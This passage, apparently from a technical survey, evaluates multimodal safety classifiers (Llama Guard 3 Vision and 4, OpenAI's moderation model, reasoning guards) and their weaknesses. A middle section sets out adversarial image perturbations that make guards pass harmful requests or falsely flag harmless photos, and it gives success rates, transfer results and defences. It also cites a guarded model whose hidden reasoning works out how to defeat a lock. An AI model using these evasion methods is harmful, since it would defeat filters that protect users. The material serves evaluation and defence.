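Chi and colleagues added one rule specifically for images. If a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks "What makes her famous?", any answer that tries to identify the person counts as a privacy violation, even if the name is wrong. This is much stricter than the written definition of privacy, since a film star's name is not private. The rule is practical because the guard only has to detect the attempt, without identifying the person itself. But if a newspaper wanted a model to caption press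 photographs, the guard would flag almost every correct caption.

The weakest category is child sexual exploitation, with an F1 of 0.698. Chi and colleagues report only F1 by category, so readers can't tell whether the guard mainly misses harmful responses or mainly raises false alarms, problems an operator would handle very differently. The same F1 could come from a guard that raises no false alarms in this category and catches 54% of the harmful responses, or from one that catches all of them but is wrong in nearly half its alarms.

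Defamation and elections are among the guard's highest-scoring categories, but Chi and colleagues warn that judging them may require current facts, and they recommend more complex systems for uses where these hazards matter most. The guard can't look up whether a polling station has moved, for example. Its high scores may mean that the test contained mostly obvious falsehoods.

### How Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision

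The training data paired images with prompts written by people. Meta's Llama models then produced both harmless and harmful responses. Because these models normally refuse harmful requests, Chi and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The labels came from people or from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger language model. The final dataset had 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification.

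Meta's researchers also took text-only examples from the training set of the earlier Llama Guard 3 and added copies paired with dummy images. They don't explain why they added the copies, but these could teach the guard that harmful text is still harmful when it comes with an irrelevant image.

Using Llama models to write responses and label examples is inexpensive, but it makes the guard depend on one family of models. As with ShieldGemma 2, the guard can learn the labelling model's mistakes. Harmful responses from another company's model may look different from those of a jailbroken Llama, and Meta's internal test doesn't measure how much this difference affects the guard's performance.

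During training, Chi and colleagues shuffled the category list and dropped only categories that the example did not violate. Qu and colleagues and LlavaGuard's developers used examples in which the violated category is missing or exempted and the correct answer is "safe", but Chi and colleagues do not describe any. This matters if, for example, a medical company deletes the specialized advice category so that its users can photograph rashes and ask what they are. The company should test whether Llama Guard 3 Vision then passes medical answers or still flags them.

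### Prompts are harder to judge than responses

Chi and colleagues compared their guard with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that received the same taxonomy but no training for the task.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | 89.1% | 62.3% | 0.733 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, responses | 96.1% | 91.6% | 0.938 | 1.6% |
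| GPT-4o, prompts | 54.4% | 84.3% | 0.661 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o, responses | 57.9% | 78.8% | 0.667 | 24.3% |

GPT-4o caught more of the harmful prompts, but it flagged nearly half the harmless ones. As with GPT-4o mini, some of those flags were refusals to classify the prompt.

Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 38% of harmful prompts but only 8% of harmful responses. Part of the gap comes from ambiguous requests, such as "how do I buy this" sent with a picture of a lamp and a handgun, where only the response shows which object the user means. Prompts are also harder to classify because the taxonomy defines harm in responses, so the guard has to predict what sort of answer the user is trying to get. In Meta's own attack tests, deliberately altered pictures also made the guard miss harmful prompts far more often than harmful responses.

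If 1% of real prompts are harmful, the guard would catch 62 of the 100 harmful ones in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 515 of the rest, a precision of 11%. If 1% of responses are harmful, it would catch 92 of the 100 harmful ones in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 158 of the rest, a precision of 37%.

That second figure is probably too high, because a well-trained guarded model refuses most harmful requests. If it refuses 90 of the 100 harmful prompts, only 10 of the 10,000 responses are harmful. The guard catches about 9 of them and still raises about 160 false alarms, so precision falls to 5%. The more harmful requests the guarded model refuses, the larger the share of alarms that are false, even though the guard hasn't changed.

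Chi and colleagues optimised Llama Guard 3 Vision for English and trained it with one image per prompt. They advise against using it to classify images alone or text alone. They also warn that its accuracy may vary with image size, because the software rescales every image to the same four chunks.

### Llama Guard 4 and its unexplained test results

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025 to replace both Llama Guard 3 Vision and the 8-billion-parameter text guard. It has 12 billion parameters, one billion more than Llama Guard 3 Vision. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* describes how the company made it from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. In Scout, certain layers contain one shared block and 16 alternative blocks, and a router sends each token to some of them. Meta removed the alternative blocks and the routers, kept the shared block, and fine-tuned the remaining model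 for safety classification. The guard can run on a single graphics processor.

Its fine-tuning data combined the training sets of the two older guards, conversations that mostly contained two to five images, and more examples in other languages. About three quarters of the data was text only. The software now divides each image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, so a larger image gets more tiles instead of a fixed four chunks, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. The taxonomy gained a fourteenth category, abuse of code interpreters, which applies only to text.

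Meta lists seven languages besides English for text, but its documentation specifies that text accompanying an image should be in English. Meta also states that Llama Guard doesn't support images made with generative AI. An operator therefore can't rely on it to check an image generator's output, and usually can't tell whether a user's upload was made with AI.

Meta tested the guard on responses in an internal test set and published the change from the older guards. The last two columns below come from subtracting that change.

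| Test set | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Older guard's recall | Older guard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | 65% | 53% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 45% | 51% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | 31% | 30% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | 41% | 35% |

The gain with one image is 10 points of recall at the same false positive rate. The gain with several images is 20 points, but that comparison was uneven because Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image. Meta gave it the last picture in each conversation, so it could not catch harm that depended on an earlier one. The set with several images also seems easier, since Llama Guard 3 Vision had higher recall on it than on the set with one image, even with most of the pictures missing.

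In November 2024, Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 91.6% of harmful responses, but the figures published with Llama Guard 4 put the same guard's rate at about 31%. Meta doesn't explain the difference. The newer figures give every category equal weight, but that can't be the main reason, because an equal-weight average of the 13 F1 scores from 2024 is 0.876, compared with 0.30 in the newer figures. A lower share of harmful responses in the newer test set can't explain it either, because recall, the percentage of harmful responses caught, doesn't depend on that share. The newer test set must be far harder or follow different labelling rules. The 91.6% comes from one internal test and is a poor guide to how much harm the guard would catch elsewhere.

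Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 41% on conversations with one image, so it missed most of the harmful responses. Meta left other companies' guards out of its comparison because, it said, they follow different policies.

Meta recommends using the guard on both prompts and responses for extra security. Checking only the response lets the guarded model respond safely to a bad request, for instance by offering support to someone who asks about self-harm. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more than checking responses did, but also led to more refusals. Meta gives no figures for either effect.

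### What OpenAI's moderation model checks in a picture

OpenAI released its own model for text and images, omni-moderation, in September 2024. Developers call it over the internet at no charge, whereas anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download and run Llama Guard. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o and can judge an image alone or with text. It covers 13 categories, but only six apply to images.

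| Categories | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Violence; graphic violence | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm; intent to self-harm; instructions for self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | Yes | No |
| Hate; hate with threats | Yes | No |
| Harassment; harassment with threats | Yes | No |
| Advice on wrongdoing; advice on violent wrongdoing | Yes | No |

OpenAI said at launch that it was working to extend image support to more categories. As of November 2026, more than two years later, its developer guide and *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, still list the same six. The model doesn't classify audio.

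OpenAI's categories also differ in kind from Meta's. Its violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, whether or not anyone approves of it. OpenAI's example of a flagged image is a frame from a war film, with a violence score above 0.8. Under Meta's definitions, Llama Guard should pass a conversation in which a user uploads that frame and asks which film it comes from. Neither result is an error, and the operator of a film site would have to decide what to do with the score.

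OpenAI describes the scores as calibrated, so about 80 of every 100 items that score 0.8 for a category should belong to it. This holds only for content with roughly the same share of harm as the calibration data, and OpenAI did not give that share in its announcement. Suppose half of the calibration data was harmful. A score of 0.8 then raises the odds that an item is harmful from even to 4 to 1. In traffic where 1% of items are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the same evidence raises them only to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. An operator should therefore check how often items with a given score are harmful in a sample of its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

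In 2024 OpenAI expected scores to be more consistent from one version of the model to the next, but it now warns in its guide that developers may need to recalibrate rules based on scores, including thresholds, as it upgrades the model. Developers can request the dated 2024 version by name.

The published accuracy figures don't help much with images. In a June 2026 document, OpenAI gives one score per category, the area under the precision-recall curve. This summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The scores run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but all are for text, and the tests date from the 2024 release. The main results in the launch announcement were a 42% improvement on a test of 40 languages and better scores in nearly all of them. These don't measure image accuracy either, so a developer who wants to know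 how many violent pictures the model misses has to test it.

### What "safe" means for a category the model does not check

Hate is a text-only category in OpenAI's moderation model, and according to OpenAI's guide, the model returns a score of 0 for such categories when the input is only an image. If a user uploads a cartoon that shows a religious group as vermin and types nothing with it, the hate score will be 0. The overall flag will probably be "false" as well if the cartoon contains no violence, self-harm or sexual content. The score is not evidence that the cartoon is harmless. Recall for hateful pictures in this category is zero by design, so lowering the threshold doesn't help.

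Adding text can make the result more misleading. If the user writes "my uncle drew this" under the cartoon, the model bases its hate score only on those four words. The score will be low because the words are harmless, but it doesn't measure whether the drawing is hateful.

A screenshot of a threatening message has the same problem, because harassment is also a text-only category. The operator can partly fix this by extracting the words with OCR and submitting them as text, so that all 13 categories apply. The cartoon has no words to extract, so the operator needs another guard whose policy covers hateful images, such as LlavaGuard.

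OpenAI's service lists the input types that each score covers. Software can use this list to record "not checked" when a score is zero only because the service didn't check that type of input. Otherwise, a monthly summary could show no hateful images on a platform that has many.

The category for sexual content involving minors in OpenAI's moderation model covers only text, and OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of a separate image classifier for approved organisations on 16 November 2026.

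Gaps in Llama Guard's checks are hard to see for a different reason, which is that it returns a single "safe" for all the hazards on its list, with no separate scores to inspect. If an operator sends Llama Guard 3 Vision only the last of three pictures, as Meta did in its comparison, a "safe" verdict doesn't show that two pictures were missing. It also doesn't show whether the conversation was in an unsupported language or a picture came from an image generator.

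Since June 2026, developers have been able to request OpenAI's moderation scores along with a generated answer. If the check can't finish, they receive an error instead of the scores, and software that blocks only flagged content will let the answer through. If the application shows the answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, when the user may already have read it.

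## Images altered to fool the guard and the model it protects, 2024 to 2026

Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 38% of the harmful prompts in Meta's test set, even though none of the pictures had been altered to deceive it. An attacker can raise that miss rate with an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change to a picture. The same kind of change can keep a known picture from matching a hash database. It can also make a guard pass a harmful request or reject a harmless picture.

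### The size limit and the attacker's access

A digital picture usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers limit a perturbation by capping how much any of these numbers may change. Under a limit of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. That is a change of about 3% of the full range in either direction, which people seldom notice. A limit of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

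Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and "black-box" if they can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels or scores. Full knowledge is a realistic assumption for a downloadable guard such as Llama Guard. Black-box attacks are slower but still possible. According to NIST, recent methods can evade a classifier with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000. Suspending accounts after a few flagged uploads would make even that difficult.

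### Why pictures are an easier target than text

An attacker with full access to the guard can calculate whether slightly raising a given colour value would make the answer "safe" more or less likely. Llama Guard 3 Vision's four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels contain about 3.8 million colour values. Changing one has almost no effect, but small changes to all of them, each in the direction that makes "safe" more likely, can together change the verdict.

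Text can't be altered by tiny amounts the way pixels can. The attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the calculation that works for pixels poorly predicts what a swap will do. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. The better one succeeded in at most 8% of cases. The attacks also failed to find a working text in cases built to have one. Attacks using images easily made similar chatbots produce toxic text.

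Carlini and colleagues concluded that the text attacks of the time were too weak to show whether a model was safe, and expected stronger ones to appear. Meta's test of its own guard shows that they were right.

### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi and colleagues attacked their own guard with full access to it. They used 100 harmful conversations that included a picture, and another 100 without pictures for a text attack that adds a computed string of characters. The table shows how often the guard judged harmful material safe.

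| What the attacker changed | What the guard judged | Judged safe before | Judged safe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, up to 8/255 | Prompt | 21% | 70% |
| Picture, no limit | Prompt | 21% | 82% |
| Picture, up to 8/255 | Response | 6% | 22% |
| Picture, no limit | Response | 6% | 27% |
| Text added to the prompt | Prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Text added to the prompt | Response | 16% | 30% |
| Text added to the response | Response | 16% | 75% |

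Each set has only 100 conversations, so any of these percentages could be off by up to about ten points, but the gap between 70% and 22% is far too large to be chance.

The response check held up better because the attacker can't alter most of what it judges. The picture is part of what the guard judges in a prompt but only context for a response, and instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever picture came before them. Even an attacker who could replace the entire picture got only 27% of harmful responses through. Chi and colleagues describe the guard as "effectively ignoring" attacks on the prompt when it judges responses. That is too strong, since the share of harmful responses it missed nearly quadrupled at 8/255, an increase they acknowledge is substantial.

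The text results fit the same explanation. Adding a string to the prompt raised the share of missed responses from 16% to 30%, while adding one to the response raised it to 75%. To use the second method, an attacker has to get the guarded model to give a harmful answer and write out the string. The string must also work with an answer the attacker hasn't seen, which Chi and colleagues consider much harder.

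They regard their figures as a reasonable upper bound on the guard's weakness in practice. In support of this, they computed each attack knowing the harmful response, which a real attacker wouldn't see if the guard blocked it. But each attack stopped after at most 100 rounds of adjustment, so an attacker who ran more rounds might do better. The 82% for prompts may also include cases where "safe" was the right verdict, because replacing the picture destroys any request that depends on it. That figure matters mainly for requests where the text is harmful on its own and the attacker adds a picture only to mislead the guard.

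### Passing both checks with one picture

To get a harmful answer, an attacker must get the picture and question past the guard's prompt check, get the guarded model to comply, and then get the model's answer past the guard's response check.

Suppose the attacker uses pictures altered within 8/255. From Meta's test, take 0.70 as the chance of passing the prompt check and 0.22 as the chance that a harmful answer passes the response check. Assume that the guarded model complies half the time. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of success is

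0.70 × 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.077

or about 8 in 100 attempts. If they coincide as much as possible, every attempt that can pass the response check also gets through the first two stages, and the chance rises to 0.22. With unaltered pictures and the same assumption about the guarded model, the independent figure would be 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.06, or about 0.006. So the attack still makes success roughly twelve times as likely, even with both checks in place.

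The true figure could also be below 0.077. Chi and colleagues measured attacks on the prompt check and the response check separately, but a real attacker needs one picture that fools both and still lets the guarded model answer. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* that perturbations reduced Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy in answering questions about pictures, though by less than LLaVA's. A picture that fools the guard may therefore also spoil the answer the attacker wanted.

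However, repeated attempts favour the attacker. If each attempt has a 0.077 probability of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 55% of the time, unless the operator notices the failures and stops the attacker.

### Why the guard and the model may fail together

Meta made Llama Guard 3 Vision by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 Vision, a model that the guard might well protect. Google made ShieldGemma 2 from Gemma 3 in the same way. Building a guard like this takes relatively little compute, but the guard and the guarded model then start with the same vision encoder. If a perturbation makes that encoder turn a picture of a handgun into a vector more typical of a lamp, the language models in both the guard and the guarded model receive the wrong vector.

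Models from different developers can share an encoder. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) notes that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder with different language models. Image perturbations within 4/255 reduced LLaVA's average score on captioning and question-answering tests from 76.2 to 1.0, and OpenFlamingo's from 53.0 to 0.4.

Shared training data can also make a guard and the model it protects fail together, even when the image hasn't been altered. If the Llama models that helped produce Llama Guard 3 Vision's training data don't classify a certain kind of request as harmful, a guarded Llama model may answer it, and the guard may have learned to classify the answer as safe.

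Evidence is mixed on whether sharing an encoder is enough for attacks to transfer between models. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports a 52.8% success rate against commercial models with several safeguards. It also found that images computed against one vision encoder worked on models the attackers had not used. But Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their images always worked on the model they were computed for but almost never transferred, even between models with the same encoder or the same language model.

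Schaeffer and colleagues found that altered images partly transferred between near-identical models, which had the same encoder, language model and starting parameters, and overlapping training data. On a scale of how harmful and useful the answers were, the attacked model reached about 87.5%, while the other models rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training weakened the effect, and an image computed for one version of a model had little effect on a version trained for three times as long.

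A guard and the guarded model it was fine-tuned from are more like these near-identical pairs than like two unrelated models, but the fine-tuning may have made them less alike. The attacker also wants different outputs from the two, "safe" from the guard and a harmful answer from the guarded model. Meta tested only the guard, so its results don't show where between 0 and 0.22 the joint figure falls.

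### Harmless pictures that trigger the guard

An attacker could also benefit from making a guard flag safe content. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who posts altered pictures of pets or landscapes online for other people to use. When someone downloads one and asks an AI service to remove the background, the service replies that the picture violates its policy. A competitor could use this to make the service look unreliable. Chi and colleagues mention in a footnote that an attacker could make the guard flag a safe conversation, but say this "does not seem to be a useful goal", which is true if attackers submit only their own pictures.

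The attacker doesn't know what people will ask about the picture. An older method, which computed the perturbation for a fixed set of questions, triggered Llama Guard 3 Vision 96.5% of the time with those questions but only 68.7% of the time with new, realistic ones. Shi and colleagues instead moved the picture's vector towards those of many unsafe pictures, while checking the verdict on sample questions. The guard then tends to classify the picture as unsafe whatever the question.

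They altered 100 ordinary photographs from each of two collections and tested them on four open guards, with full access to each guard. The guards were Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard, QwenGuard (a version of LlavaGuard built on another base model), and ShieldVLM, which reasons about the picture and text before giving a verdict. The table gives the attack success rate for each collection with realistic new questions.

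| Guard | Limit of 8/255 | Limit of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4%, 80.5% | 82.8%, 84.3% |
| LlavaGuard | 77.5%, 74.0% | 79.2%, 78.7% |
| QwenGuard | 80.6%, 78.4% | 85.9%, 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4%, 72.8% | 75.6%, 77.2% |

The paper's headline range of 78% to 84% matches the results for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but the range across all four guards is 70% to 86%. Before the attack, the guards flagged almost none of these photographs.

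The attacker can also choose which harm label the guard assigns. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled about 80% of the altered photographs "violent crimes" when that was the target, and about the same share "sex-related crimes" in a separate run. An operator who suspends accounts over such labels would be suspending people over holiday photographs.

Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible. They support this with sample pictures and a computed measure of visual difference, which rose from 0.21 to 0.31 when they doubled the limit. They report no test on human viewers, and some people might notice the larger changes.

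The harm would probably be concentrated on a few users and images. If 1,000 out of a million requests contained an altered picture and a guard wrongly flagged 80% of them, it would raise 800 extra false alarms, while a guard with a 2% false positive rate already raises about 20,000 on that much traffic. But an attacker who alters a popular meme template or a company's logo could cause the guard to block the same group of people repeatedly.

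### Defences and what they cost

Meta recommends checking both the prompt and the response, and adding a guard that reads only text. Changes to the picture can affect a text-only guard's verdict only by changing the model's answer, but the guard also lacks the context that the picture gives. When an image is altered to cause a false alarm, the prompt check is the problem, because it can block the request before there is any response to judge.

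Adversarial training addresses the weakness in the model itself. The developer generates altered pictures during training and teaches the model to give the right answer on them. Schlarmann and colleagues applied this to CLIP's encoder alone. For each picture x, they searched for the altered version z, within the size limit, whose vector was furthest from the one the original encoder gave x. They then trained the new encoder to reduce

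‖new vector of z − original vector of x‖²

The new encoder gives unaltered pictures nearly the same vectors as the old one does, so it can replace the old one without retraining the rest of the model. Training the new encoder took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Average score, unaltered pictures | Average score, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
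| Trained against 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| Trained against 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

This is a real gain, but LLaVA still lost most of its ability under attack, and it also got worse on ordinary pictures. A guard with the same decline would make more errors on ordinary traffic, which is nearly all of what it checks.

Results on detecting unsafe pictures are more encouraging. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used hardened CLIP encoders to classify pictures by their similarity to other pictures. Under an attack at 8/255 meant to make unsafe pictures look safe, the hardened encoder was 75% accurate, while the alternatives fell below 40%. On unaltered pictures, its accuracy was above 90%, close to that of ordinary CLIP. This task is much simpler than judging a conversation, so a hardened Llama Guard might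 not do as well.

Adversarial training protects a model against the kind of change used in that training. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that hardened encoders don't address failures in the wider system, such as a model obeying text it reads in a picture. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, found that harmful requests written in images could get past both text filters and the model's safety training. Many real attackers don't compute their changes to an image. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 evasive samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Ordinary changes such as conversion to greyscale can also alter a guard's verdict.

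Defences that need less computation process the picture before it reaches the guard. JPEG compression reduced the success rate of the false-alarm attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, blurring reduced it to 67.0% and smoothing to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues had not designed their pictures to survive these steps, and an attacker who expected them could probably succeed more often. *SmoothGuard* (2025) adds random noise to the input, generates several answers and chooses one from the largest group of similar answers. It protects the guarded model, and applying the same idea to a guard would mean running it several times per request. NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly broken published defences with attacks designed specifically for them, including 13 defences in a single study. It also considers detecting altered pictures about as hard as resisting them.

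Another option is to add a second guard with a different encoder. When Shi and colleagues tested images made to fool one guard on the other three, only 0.7% to 3.7% succeeded. They attribute this to the guards' different encoders. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer even between models with the same encoder, so other differences between the guards may matter as much.

Low transfer protects the operator only if the attacker can't get a copy of both guards. Schaeffer and colleagues also computed single pictures to attack groups of eight models at once. Each picture worked on all eight, and finding it took about as many steps as attacking one model. These attacks targeted guarded models, but two downloadable guards could well have the same problem. An operator who uses a public guard therefore gains more by adding a private one than a second public one.

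The operator also has to decide what to do when the two guards disagree. If the system blocks a request when either guard flags it, a harmful picture must fool both to get through, but a harmless holiday photograph altered to cause a false alarm needs to trigger only one. If the system blocks only when both flag it, a harmful picture gets through by fooling one guard, although the altered photograph must now trigger both. The operator can avoid choosing between these errors by sending disagreements to a slower check, such as a human reviewer, but an attacker could then flood the reviewers with altered photographs.

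## Guards that reason before they decide, 2025 to 2026

A reviewer who receives a disputed picture labelled only "unsafe" has to work out why the guard flagged it. LlavaGuard gives a rationale, but only after its rating. In 2025 several groups of developers trained guards to write an analysis first and base the verdict on it. They expected these "reasoning guards" to judge hard cases better, give reasons that people could read, and better handle harms missing from the training data. ShieldVLM is one example, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to video and audio.

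### How GuardReasoner-VL learned to reason

Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, trained a reasoning guard for text, images and the two together. They worked in five steps:

1. They collected about 123,000 labelled samples. Roughly 64,000 were text, 46,000 paired text with an image, and 13,000 were images alone, from UnsafeBench, Hateful Memes and other collections.
2. GPT-4o wrote an analysis of each sample, in 631,000 short steps altogether. Its instructions included the correct label and told it not to mention having seen it.
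3. They fine-tuned two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to write the analysis and then the label.
4. They ran the result on every sample four times and kept the samples it always got wrong. They also combined random pairs of these, joining the texts and merging the pictures. A combined sample counted as harmful if either half was harmful, so the guard had to find harmful content among harmless content.
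5. They trained on about 12,000 of these hard samples with reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 analyses and verdicts for each sample, a formula scored them, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely.

In the last step, clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Liu and colleagues started with a limit of about 20% and shrank it towards zero. Large early changes let the model try different ways of reasoning, and small later ones refine what it has learned.

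The scoring formula also takes length into account:

reward = (s − 1) / min(length, β)²

Here s is 1 if the labels for the prompt and the response are both right, 0.5 if one is right, and 0 if neither is right or the format is wrong. Length runs from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of length, but the penalty for a mistake shrinks as the analysis gets longer. With β = 1, an answer with one wrong label gets −8 at length 0.25 and −2 at length 0.5.

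The setting β limits this effect. In a version called Eco, β is 1/6, so writing more than that no longer reduces the penalty. The 3-billion-parameter Eco model wrote an average of 187 tokens and had an average F1 of 77.27 out of 100, compared with 213 tokens and 77.65 for the standard version.

### What the 19-point lead measures

Liu and colleagues report that their larger model beat the runner-up by an average of 19.27 F1 points. The table shows F1 across text and image tests, weighted by the size of each test set.

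| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 79.07 | 77.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, without safety training | 56.53 | 61.58 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 48.03 | 54.01 |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 44.95 | 42.96 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 44.20 | 25.69 |

The runner-up is Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model Liu and colleagues built their guard from. The 19-point gap therefore reflects everything they added, including 123,000 labelled samples, and reasoning may account for only a small part of it. The image tests also suited their guard, because the images without text came from the same collections as its training images. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.48 on those images, but Meta advises against using it on images alone.

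GuardReasoner-VL 7B had a much smaller lead on text, where strong guards without reasoning already existed. It scored 79.88 on text prompts, compared with 77.99 for WildGuard, and 79.42 on text responses, compared with 78.67 for MD-Judge.

Liu and colleagues ran the more informative comparison by fine-tuning the same models on the same samples without the analyses. They report that the versions trained with reasoning did better, but they show the gap in a chart and don't discuss its size.

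### ProGuard and risks that are not on the list

A guard with a fixed harm taxonomy has no label for a harm that its developers didn't foresee. ProGuard, from December 2025, is trained to name such harms. During training, Yu and colleagues removed random categories from the taxonomy in the prompt. If the right category was missing, the model had to recognise that no listed category fitted and suggest a name. The reward depended on how close that name was in meaning to synonyms for the missing category.

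The ProGuard paper tested whether guards could recognise that the right category was missing by removing half the categories from each of seven test sets. ProGuard 7B scored between 57 and 68, compared with 32 to 57 for GPT-4o mini and 15 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two general-purpose models tended to wrongly put unsafe content in one of the remaining categories. ProGuard's scores are less impressive than its lead suggests, because a guard that always answered "not on the list" would score about 67 if removing half the categories affects about half the samples.

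Suggesting a useful name was even harder. ProGuard 7B averaged between 6 and 33 out of 100 on the similarity score. Yu and colleagues had trained it to maximise that score, but Gemini still beat it on two of the seven sets.

Unlike the guard that Qu and colleagues trained, ProGuard learned from this training to flag an unsafe image even if the list omits the category the image violates. That helps an operator who forgot a category, but one who deleted "weapons" because it runs a hunting forum would still get alarms about rifles.

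On ordinary safe-or-unsafe decisions, ProGuard 7B beat GuardReasoner-VL 7B on prompts that combined text and images (88.36 against 80.45) and was about level on text prompts. The test with combined prompts came from a collection that had also supplied ProGuard's training data. ProGuard also wrote much shorter reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the supervised stage in which a model learns to copy another model's analyses. It averaged 52 tokens of reasoning, compared with 114 for a version that began with supervised training, and neither was clearly more accurate.

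### Checking the guarded model's own reasoning

Many guarded models now reason before they answer too, and their reasoning can contain harmful content that the answer leaves out. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who uploads a picture of a locked electrical distribution box. In its reasoning, the model works out in detail how to get past the lock, but its answer advises the user to call a professional. A guard that checks only the question and answer will probably pass this exchange, and one that reads the reasoning without the picture may not identify what the lock protects.

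GuardTrace-VL takes a picture, a question, and a model's reasoning and answer as input, then writes an analysis followed by a judgement. Xiang and colleagues trained this 3-billion-parameter guard on 9,862 examples and tested it on 2,000 more. Its average F1 was 93.10, compared with 88.86 for GPT-5, 79.55 for Llama Guard 4 and 74.32 for GuardReasoner-VL 7B.

All the guards received the reasoning, but only GuardTrace-VL had trained on examples of this kind. The labels also favoured it. About 14% of the test examples were labelled "potentially harmful", a middle rating that GuardTrace-VL had learned to use. The scoring counted these as harmful, so a guard would lose points for passing one that its own policy allowed.

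Xiang and colleagues also tested whether an analysis helps a model not trained as a guard. They asked a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters to label 150 examples and compared its labels with those of experts. Its accuracy was 90.0% with a written analysis and 79.3% without one. The analysis mainly prevented false alarms, raising precision from 61% to 88%, while recall fell from 84% to 78%. This suggests that reasoning helps a large model working from instructions alone, though the sample is small.

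### ResponseGuard and the same data without the analyses

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) is the most direct challenge to reasoning in vision guards. Na trained a 2-billion-parameter guard called ResponseGuard on the same samples and labels that Liu and colleagues had used, but without the analyses. ResponseGuard generates no text.

ResponseGuard reads the question, the answer and any picture in one pass and condenses them into a single vector, a step called pooling. It compares this vector with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. For each group, it computes

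group score = log of the average of exp(cosine similarity / 0.2)

and then turns the harmful score minus the safe score into a probability. Suppose the similarities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the harmful references, and 0.3 and 0.1 to the safe ones. The group scores are 1.88 and 1.12, and the difference of 0.76 gives a probability of harm of 0.68. The closest reference counts most, so different references can represent different kinds of harm.

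The table compares F1 with the two 3-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner-VL.

| Test | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL | Eco version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, text | 79.71 | 78.83 | 79.31 |
| Responses, image and text | 71.60 | 71.19 | 72.01 |
| **Responses, overall** | 77.31 | 76.56 | 77.14 |
| Prompts, text | 77.76 | 78.74 | 78.43 |
| Prompts, image alone | 65.52 | 70.93 | 66.79 |
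| Prompts, image and text | 82.41 | 86.47 | 85.82 |
| **Prompts, overall** | 75.91 | 78.71 | 77.39 |

On responses, the result is closer to a tie than a win for ResponseGuard. It led on the two largest text sets, which dominate the weighted average. If all six response sets count equally, it averages 79.7, GuardReasoner-VL 79.6 and Eco 80.0. On prompts, the standard reasoning guard was ahead by 2.8 points, mostly because of the two tests with images. (Na calls both "image-only", but one of them pairs each image with text.)

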